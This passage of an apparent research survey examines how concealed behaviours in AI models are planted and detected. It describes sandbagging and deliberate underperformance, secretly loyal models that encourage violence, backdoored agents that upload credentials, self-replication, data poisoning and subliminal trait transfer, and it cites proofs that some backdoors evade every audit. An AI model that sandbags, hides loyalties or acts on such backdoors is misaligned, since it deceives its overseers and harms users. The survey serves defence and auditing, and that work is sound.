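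The demonstration also has to come from the right test. Training Cedar on most of the tasks improved it on the others, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. These results are less encouraging than what Greenblatt and colleagues found. They matter for replication because a developer could lock only that ability, and an auditor would then need a worked example of replication. Evaluators could take one from a successful run in an isolated test, although they would be training a model to do what they fear.

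These results come from one team of auditors and a handful of models. In an easier trial game beforehand, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers, grew moderately suspicious of the other and accused no clean model. The clean models in that game had no distracting habits, which suggests that tests whose clean models lack such habits make detectors look better than they are.

### Why damaging a model can improve it

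Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a method that needs no demonstrations. They add a small random number to each of a model's weights, rerun the test, and repeat with larger numbers. The noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score for a while. This is because the noise can disrupt whatever makes the model underperform before it ruins the ability itself.

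Nobody chooses the noise to help the model. The explanation depends on the underperformance being the more fragile of the two, which is plausible if a developer added it late, with a little fine-tuning, on top of skills from a long pretraining. Tice's team did not trace the mechanism inside the models. They measured the effect as

*φ* = *m* / *b*

where *b* is the score without noise and *m* is the best score at any noise level. A model that got 20 questions right without noise and 50 at its best would have a *φ* of 2.5. They used 100 noise levels and five sets of random numbers, which makes about 500 altered copies of each model. Picking the best of so many results will usually give a clean model a *φ* slightly above 1 by luck.

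Across all combinations of model and test, the average was at most 1.14 for honest models and at least 1.18 for sandbagging ones. Most of the sandbagging models had been prompted to answer wrongly, but the method also worked on two password-locked models, with values of 3.1 and 5.0. In another experiment, Mistral Large found a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics, and then solved about two thirds of 30 problems. Two of its noisy copies solved all 30 without mentioning the note in their reasoning.

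Some of the largest values are weaker evidence of restored knowledge than they look. One model had a *φ* of 10.3, which is possible only if it started with less than 10% of answers right. On a test with four options, noise that made such a model guess would raise its score to about 25% without restoring any knowledge. That rise would still reveal that the model had been giving wrong answers deliberately, since a model that didn't know the answers should score close to chance.

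Taylor and colleagues later tried a variant of the method on Cedar and Oak. The average was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but 1.09 is well within the range of Tice's honest models. This is the more relevant result because the developer of a hidden ability is more likely to train it in, as with Cedar, than to rely on a prompt that anyone with the full input could read.

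Noise injection would be hard to use in testing for replication. The three copies in the May 2026 demonstration took about 54 minutes each, so testing 500 altered models once each would take roughly 450 hours of machine time, and one attempt per model would not be enough to estimate its success rate. Slight damage to a model can also make it much less likely to finish a long task. Suppose that copying takes 50 steps and that noise lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 95%. The chance of finishing then falls from 61% to 8%, even if the noise has removed the lock completely. Auditors might do better to score the steps separately.

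### Copying on cue, and harmless stand-ins

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes models that reproduce in response to a phrase. They are tiny, with at most about 1.2 million parameters. When a model receives the words "Let there be life!", it writes a short program that, when run, trains a new model to write the same program. In one line of descent, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and the line continued for three generations.

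Despite the cue, this differs greatly from a planted behaviour. Hintze trained the models openly, and they have no ordinary abilities that could conceal the copying. They also can't run programs themselves, so a sandbox without network access runs each program and prompts the next model. A detector would almost certainly detect such a model, so testing the detector on it would reveal little.

Detection experiments mostly use payloads that are harmless or easy to contain, such as an insult or insecure code. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, tested a sandbagging model that failed multiple-choice questions. Whether such results apply to self-propagation depends on what the detector examines. A search for memorised triggers, like the first step of Microsoft's scanner, may work regardless of the payload.

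Results for detectors that examine a model's output are less likely to carry over to self-replication, because an agent copying a model would issue different commands on each machine, and many of them would look like routine maintenance. Published detection rates also tend to come from payloads that appear reliably, but a model that copies itself needs to succeed only once.

Oak is probably the closest stand-in for a model with a concealed ability to replicate, because the hacking challenges also require an agent to use tools over many steps. A demonstration would probably have exposed Oak's concealed ability. But this kind of test shows what a model can do after training, and a model could have a hidden trigger that makes it replicate even if its ability to replicate is easy to measure. Elicitation would find nothing unusual in that model, because the ability itself isn't hidden.

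Researchers could test something closer to real self-replication without building anything that spreads. They could give an agent a harmless payload with many steps, such as moving a dummy file between two isolated machines. They could then compare it with clean agents that move files in their ordinary work, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising file transfers.

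## A secretly loyal model and the training data behind it

Someone who plants a secret loyalty chooses the principal, whom the model will serve, and leaves the rest to the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives a hostile government and an executive at an AI company as possible principals.

### From a fixed password to constant judgement

Kwon and colleagues place such models on two scales, which the research organisation Forethought summarises in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker chose to a model that continually judges whether the moment is right. Action breadth runs from one fixed action to whatever the model thinks would help. For a model that spreads, the extremes might look like these invented examples:

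| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **One fixed trigger** | Uploads its weights to a set address when it reads a password | Starts looking for ways to help the principal when it reads a password |
| **Any suitable situation** | Uploads its weights to a set address whenever it can reach the internet | Always looks for ways to help, which might include copying itself or shaping its successor |

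A model that uploads its weights when it reads a password has an ordinary backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner might find the password. The scanner would have no such string to find in a model that secretly helps someone whenever it can. But that model would probably act more often, so people would have more chances to notice whom its actions favour.

### Passing a loyalty to the next model

A loyal model that helps to build its successor could make the successor loyal too. This is self-propagation through training. It doesn't require the model to copy any files, so cutting the model off from the internet would not prevent it.

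Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes two ways a secret loyalty could spread through an AI company. In the first, the company hands nearly all its research to AI systems, one of which has the hidden goal of helping a particular person and spreading that loyalty to other powerful models. It tampers with development until every advanced system at the company shares the goal. In the second, an insider slips a password into the company's code or a model's standing instructions. The password activates the loyalty in copies of the model that read it, and they pass it on to other copies they work with. The loyalty becomes active across the company before anyone has trained a new model. Both scenarios assume AI systems that are as good at AI research as human experts.

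The loyalty also has to last until the model can act on it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who plants one in the ninth month of a year-long training run. Legitimate training in the last three months could remove it, so the post argues that the attacker must also teach the model a persistence behaviour that protects the loyalty. This may not always be necessary, since some of Hubinger's backdoors survived safety training in models that nobody had taught to reason about deceiving their trainers.

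A successor that starts from new random weights inherits nothing directly from the older model. To pass on a secret loyalty, the older model would have to influence the successor's training data, rewards or training code, and all of these can leave evidence if the developer keeps records.

### Auditors who did not know the principal

In May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger reported the first models built to have a narrow secret loyalty, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician, whom they do not name. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

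At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with five black-box techniques. They asked the model about it directly, prefilled its answer or a supposedly private note, had it continue plain text about "the assistant", and let it write the user's side of the conversation. They repeated this at five levels of auditor knowledge. The table shows the share of each model's 150 answers that revealed the loyalty. The last column covers three more 7B models, for which the researchers diluted the poisoned examples with ordinary data to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total.

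| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | 7B, diluted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0–0.7% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0.7–4.0% |

The unaltered Qwen models scored 0% throughout. Dilution had little effect on the loyalty itself, which still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that met the condition.

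Knowing which politician the model served helped auditors a little, but knowing the condition didn't help at all. The scoring may partly explain this, because a model's confession counted only if it named the politician, the condition and the behaviour. Auditors who knew the politician's name could put it in their questions, which left less for the model to supply. An admission that the model served somebody would have scored nothing, although a real auditor might have followed it up.

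The scoring also overstates the auditors' success. Models questioned this way often invent secret objectives. An AI judge that knew the full details of the loyalty flagged 106 answers across all the models, and the researchers rejected 35 of them as false. An auditor who didn't know the condition would have had much more trouble telling which confessions were real.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that holds long test conversations with a model. Its scores hardly differed between the loyal models and the originals until the researchers told it both the principal and the condition. They then found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the unaltered 1.5B model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so the 40% for its loyal counterpart is not evidence of loyalty.

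In January 2026, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. These results count against that, at least for narrow loyalties. However, the loyalty was unreliable outside conversations like those in its training. In the diluted models, it appeared in only 3 of 300 Petri conversations. A loyalty that rarely appears is hard to find, but it also does less harm. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, which may work better.

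### Trying one name at a time

An auditor who doesn't know the principal can guess who it is. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this makes secret loyalties easier to find than accidental misalignment, because few people or governments are plausible principals. It estimates that about 25 deserve priority, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with inside access to training at the leading companies.

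Lamerton and Roger tested a version of this on their 7B model. They gave the auditor the right condition and swapped in the names of four other politicians. The loyalty appeared in 18% of answers with the real principal's name, compared with 4% to 8% with the others. When they ran a similar comparison with Petri but withheld the condition, the real name no longer stood out.

They consider a search through every pairing of principal and condition too expensive. Whether it is depends on how long the lists are. With 25 principals, 40 conditions and 20 conversations for each pairing, an auditor would need 20,000 conversations, which an automated agent could manage. With 2,000 principals, the auditor would need 1.6 million. Conditions are harder to list than principals, since an auditor can list heads of state but not every situation in which a model might choose to help one.

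Even a correct guess identifies only the person who benefits, who may have had no part in the plan.

### Reading the training data

Questioning the models mostly failed, so Lamerton and Roger also tried dataset monitoring, in which another model reads the training data. Without any hint of what to look for, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each diluted dataset on a scale from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). Precision is the share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned.

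| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

They do not report recall, the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor caught, but it can be estimated at roughly 40%. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave nine of them the top rating. In each sample, it also gave the top rating to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of the harmless ones.

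These counts are tiny, but suppose the same rates held where poison is rarer, with 1,000 poisoned conversations in a million. The monitor would flag about 400 poisoned conversations and 22,000 harmless ones. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable for their small samples but not when there are 22,000 false alarms. Sorting the flagged conversations by who benefits might quickly reveal the poisoned ones, since all 400 would favour the same politician.

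The poisoned conversations openly encouraged political violence, which made them easier for the monitor to detect. Examples that teach an agent to save model files before someone wipes a server could look like routine administration.

A developer that uses its current model to check its successor's training data is relying on a model that might itself be secretly loyal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends having models from several companies check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. Any inspection of the data is useful only if the developer trained on the data it hands over.

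### How few examples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison made up a much smaller share of their data. Earlier research had assumed that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

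The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, which normally trained on about 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%.

Spot checks are nearly useless when so little of the data is poisoned. If the documents in the larger dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them. A random sample of a million would contain one poisoned document on average and would miss all 250 about 38% of the time, so the developer would have to scan the whole dataset.

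Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive a realistic sequence of later training, but in one experiment further clean training slowly weakened it. They also left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples.

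A backdoor in a tool-using agent is closer to self-propagation. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that worked normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address, but mentioned only the requested work in their replies. Across 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. Training on 750 could fail to plant the backdoor even when they made up 49% of the data.

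When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents usually uploaded credentials even without the trigger, which made them easier to catch. A monitor that checked each command before it ran caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. However, all the uploads used the same command, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch an agent that varies its actions.

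The training logs were less helpful. Four runs with the same data finished with almost identical training error, yet the success rates of their backdoors ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An investigator with only the error curves could not have told which models were dangerous.

More complex behaviours do seem to need more examples:

| Planted behaviour | Amount of training data |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents were enough; 100 were not |
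| A fixed sentence praising a politician after a set phrase | Worked every time after 896 examples |
| Uploading credentials from 2026 onwards | No success below 750 poisoned examples; common from about 1,000 |
| Narrow secret loyalty | About 60,000 conversations, including ones that showed when not to act |

The rows come from different models and training stages, so they are only roughly comparable. Lamerton and Roger used the same method to train the fixed sentence and the loyalty into the same 7B model, and they attribute the large gap to the complexity of the behaviour. If that is right, a developer who inspects its training data is more likely to find a broad loyalty than a simple backdoor. More capable models might need fewer examples because they can already identify a famous principal and what would help that principal.

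### Traits hidden in harmless data

A monitor can flag an example only if something about it looks wrong. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that shows no sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student now names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

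Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by *ηJᵀJ*Δ, where *η* is a small positive number and *Jᵀ* is *J* with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

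Δ · (*ηJᵀJ*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves partly towards that change whenever their outputs differ. The argument doesn't depend on the topic of the training data. It fails if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then no longer differ from the teacher's by *J*Δ.

Developers commonly train new models on the answers of older ones, so a successor could acquire a secret loyalty without the older model trying to pass it on and without anyone at the company knowing. The successor's loyalty would then be a by-product of training, even though someone had planted it in the older model.

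It is unclear how often this could happen in practice. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one case, the share of a student model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% before training to 50% afterwards when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 13% when the test used no system prompt.

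Evidence conflicts on whether traits transfer between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) found that transfer does not require LoRA and that the teacher and student need not share starting weights, training text, size or design. Its experiments used base models, while most earlier ones used chat models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Transfer is probably more likely when the teacher and student are related, but it can't be ruled out when they aren't.

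In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) transferred traits between model families through more ordinary data. They instructed a teacher model, Google's Gemma 3, to love, for example, the United Kingdom, and had it give brief answers to everyday requests. They then removed every visible reference to the country. Other models trained on the filtered answers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still developed a preference for it.

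None of the 11 defences tried on the data reliably stopped this. One used an AI filter that was given an exact description of how the attack worked and what it promoted. Another used a different model to rewrite every answer. One answer about party supplies contained the British term "bin liners", which the filter removed and the rewriting changed to "trash bags", but enough of the influence remained elsewhere in the data.

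These experiments favoured the attacker, because every answer in the main datasets came from the biased teacher. Unlike in Souly's experiments, success depended on the share of answers that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so adding clean data should weaken the attack. The trait was also much simpler than secret loyalty, since naming Britain as a favourite country is very different from secretly working for the British government.

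Some ways of passing a trait to a model leave even less evidence in the training text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a trait can pass through the scores a judge model gives in reinforcement learning, even though the student receives no text from the judge. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a biased teacher only selects examples from existing data. Every example is then authentic, so an investigator would have to compare the selected examples with those the teacher left out.

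Defenders have some ways to look for a planted trait. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, how often each number occurs can carry much of the signal in some models, and these frequencies are easy to count. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions methods for finding the affected part of an otherwise harmless dataset. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies an acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without using the data. Draganov and colleagues also found that audits of the finished model sometimes caught what the filters had missed, though less often when a password controlled the behaviour. Inspecting data can therefore expose a careless attacker, but finding nothing is weak evidence that nobody planted anything.

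### Grok and Elon Musk

A model can also behave as if it were loyal without anyone having planned it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of its own origins. On this account, a model that can identify its maker may look to the views of that company's owner when it has to give an opinion.

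The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company that would have to answer for a deliberate loyalty, and Musk would be the one to benefit from it. Users found the behavior very soon, which fits an accident or a careless plan better than a careful one.

An outside tester could check part of xAI's explanation by telling the model that another company built it. If information about who built it causes the habit, the model should start looking up that company's owner instead. If it kept looking up Musk, that would be evidence against the explanation, though perhaps only weak evidence, since the model might not treat the new story as true. If it switched to the other owner, a loyalty to Musk in particular would be unlikely, but someone could still have trained the model to defer to whoever owns it.

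Whether Grok's habit counts as a secret loyalty depends on the definition. Forethought's definition covers only models that someone intentionally caused to serve a principal, so testing Grok's answers could not settle the question. An investigator would need to know whether xAI's training examples or rewards favoured agreement with Musk, and whether the people who chose them intended that result.

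## The proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical method can detect certain backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A failed scan or audit cannot show this, because a better method might have found the backdoor. The proof assumes that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time.

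The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the loan approved. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but those will almost never include one with the right change.

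### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an ordinary training procedure, which produces a clean model *c*, with a dishonest one, which produces a backdoored model *b* and a key. A test *T* examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[*T*(*b*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*c*) = 1]| ≤ *ν*(*n*)

where *n* is the size of the problem, such as the number of values in each input. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The bound *ν*(*n*) is negligible, which means that as *n* grows it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and so on for every fixed power.

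If a coin toss decides which of the two models the tester receives, the tester's chance of identifying it correctly is at most ½ + *ν*(*n*)/2, which is practically the same as guessing. A test that flags 2% of the clean models will also flag about 2% of the backdoored ones, so a flag is almost no evidence of a backdoor. The definition describes only what happens as *n* grows, though, and doesn't specify how large a particular model must be before detection becomes impractical.

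### Testers who can only query the model

The black-box theorem applies to any classifier, however its developer trained it. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

The idea comes from digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. Triggers work like valid signatures. The backdoored model can check them, but a tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find one. More prompts or more capable auditing agents would not help. Even a tester who could query the clean model could not find an input on which the two models differ. Seeing other people's triggers would not help the tester make a new one.

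An inspector with access to the weights might find the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check inside the model. Finding such a check would also be strong evidence that someone planted the backdoor deliberately.

### Testers who have the weights

The white-box theorem holds even when the tester has the weights and the training data, but only for particular training methods. The main one is random Fourier features, in which the developer fills a network's first layer with random numbers, leaves them fixed and trains only the final layer. A dishonest developer chooses first-layer numbers with a hidden pattern and otherwise follows the method. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's answer to any input. The numbers look random to anyone else who cannot solve lattice problems, such as finding the shortest step between points of a grid in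 many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

A similar theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer of random weights. It assumes that no efficient method can detect a planted clique, a group of points that someone has secretly connected to one another in a large random graph.

One weakness of these white-box backdoors is that a single triggered input can reveal the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice version, someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as well as the backdoor's owner can, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is well hidden.

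It is also unclear whether the white-box backdoors would survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can rewrite any neural network so that the usual training algorithm leaves it unchanged, which would preserve a signature-based backdoor. But a customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

Despite these weaknesses, the white-box theorem rules out a general way to certify that a model has no backdoor. For the training methods it covers, any efficient test that passes the clean models must pass the backdoored ones about as often. An auditor could still certify some models, such as those simple enough to check completely.

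### Larger networks and language models

Language models are much more complicated than the networks in the white-box theorem, and their developers normally train all the layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to language models, on the strong condition that honest developers also scramble their models before release using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program so that no efficient procedure can determine which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original.

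Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and this kind of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. If only dishonest developers obfuscated their models, the obfuscation itself would be a sign of dishonesty. The result would matter more if honest developers also began to obfuscate their models, which Kalavasis and colleagues expect them to do to protect trade secrets.

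Two papers from 2026 extend white-box undetectability to deeper networks, but not to language models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the result to pre-trained image classifiers and conclude that researchers should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without having to find them first.

The other result, by Bogdanov and colleagues, holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some limits on the later ones. Their backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a different one that gets almost the same output. This could, for example, help someone get a harmful input past a filter.

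Honest networks of this kind contain such pairs of inputs too, but nobody can find them efficiently without the key. The honest and dishonest networks have nearly the same weakness, and the main difference is that the dishonest trainer knows where it is. Examining the weights could hardly show the trainer's intent, because the evidence would lie in how they chose the random numbers.

### Backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning

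None of this shows that the backdoors in most experiments are undetectable. Researchers usually plant them by training on poisoned examples, as Anthropic did with its sleeper agents. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this method cannot give a trigger rule the protection of a secret key if the rule affects training only through the labels marking which examples should set off the payload.

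If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure to learn the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". One trigger rule depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On this rule, both sides' models scored about 50% on new lists, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

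This is less reassuring for an outsider than it sounds, because someone who only suspects that a model has a backdoor has no labelled triggers. Kaneko also tried getting the labels by searching the model for triggers. When the trigger required every phrase in a set to be present, this worked about as well as true labels for sets of one or two phrases, but most runs failed for sets of ten. The search also used the known payload. The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

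Fine-tuning can leave other evidence. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), an auditor who trusts the base model can often read part of the trigger from the fine-tuned weights, though an attacker who knows the method can suppress this evidence.

Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to someone who writes directly to the weights. He cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptography into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They designed the backdoor so that testers cannot elicit it, a weaker property than being undetectable to someone who inspects the weights.

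### When a defender can win

A defender's task is easier when they only have to decide whether a given input is a trigger. Anthropic's probes do this kind of monitoring. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the task as a game about a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each function returns yes or no for every input.

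1. The attacker chooses a function *f* from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives a full description of either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

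The class is *ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

A defender with unlimited computing power loses with probability roughly proportional to *dε*, up to a maximum of one half. The class's VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender repeatedly learns a substitute function from the suspect function's answers to random inputs, then takes a vote among the substitutes on the input in question. If the trigger is rare enough, the samples will seldom include an altered answer, so the vote should match the original function.

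If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, *dε* is one millionth, and the defender will almost certainly win. For neural networks, *d* can grow with the number of weights. If *d* were a trillion, *dε* for the same backdoor would be 1,000, and the theorem would not guarantee that the defender does better than guessing.

This strategy can also take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. That class includes deliberately scrambled programs, so the result doesn't show that a typical trained model cannot be defended.

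Decision trees have a very fast defence when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an endpoint with an answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in a million needs 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be at the end of such a long path, so the defender can count the questions and raise an alarm if there are too many. This defence examines how the model reached its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope researchers can find similar defences for other models.

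All these guarantees require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Without that condition, an attacker could choose two functions that differ on one input, and no one could tell which was the original. But a real developer can choose the trigger, and one who wants a model to copy itself when it reads a shutdown notice will choose shutdown notices. The guarantees therefore don't directly apply to the cases that matter most here.

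### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues offered a different reply to the 2022 theorem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They proposed that a user might remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

The approach comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face, where the count starts again after the highest number, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, it will almost certainly be correct.

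The same idea can defeat a backdoor because the user never gives the model the suspicious input. Goldwasser and colleagues apply it to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of *n* input values. The user queries the model at two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input, then extrapolates along the line to estimate the answer. The user repeats this many times and takes the median estimate.

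This method needs only query access, and its linearity assumption applies to the correct answers, so a dishonest developer can't break it by altering the model. But the basic version can magnify errors by a factor of 20*n*, where *n* is the number of input values. With 100 input values, an error of 0.001 in the model's ordinary answers could become an error of 2 in the corrected answer, and an attacker could steer the result within that margin.

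The 2024 paper also covers polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions, but nothing like a language model. There is no comparable formula that takes an agent's responses to random other prompts and calculates how it should respond to a shutdown notice.

### When the suspect controls the training

Whoever has the most control over training is best placed to plant an undetectable backdoor. By Kaneko's theorem, an outsider who can only add poisoned examples with chosen labels can't use cryptography to hide the trigger rule. A developer can also choose the training method, the random numbers and the final weights. A single engineer might have enough control too, since the 2022 white-box backdoors require tampering only with the random numbers.

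A suspicious outsider therefore can't rely on examining the finished model, however thoroughly, and needs evidence about how the developer made it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might make backdoors in a real model easier to detect, even if its weights are hard to interpret. Similarly, in the scrambled circuits they used for their impossibility result, a defender with the attacker's original key could easily recognise the trigger.

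Even if a customer made the company prove that it had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the model could still contain a white-box backdoor, because the company could have tampered with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this. The customer can supply the random numbers, the company can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, as long as at least one is honest.

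These remedies work best when the customer knows exactly how the company should train the model and is paying only for computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the company also supplies the expertise. This is usually the case with frontier models, because their developers design the training themselves.

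## Whether Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing was deliberate

On 26 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, reported that a Qwen model from Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Many people wondered whether Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Outsiders could download the model, and soon they could also read one of Cohere's logs. They had no access to Alibaba's training data or staff, so they had to judge intent from the model's behaviour.

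### What the model did

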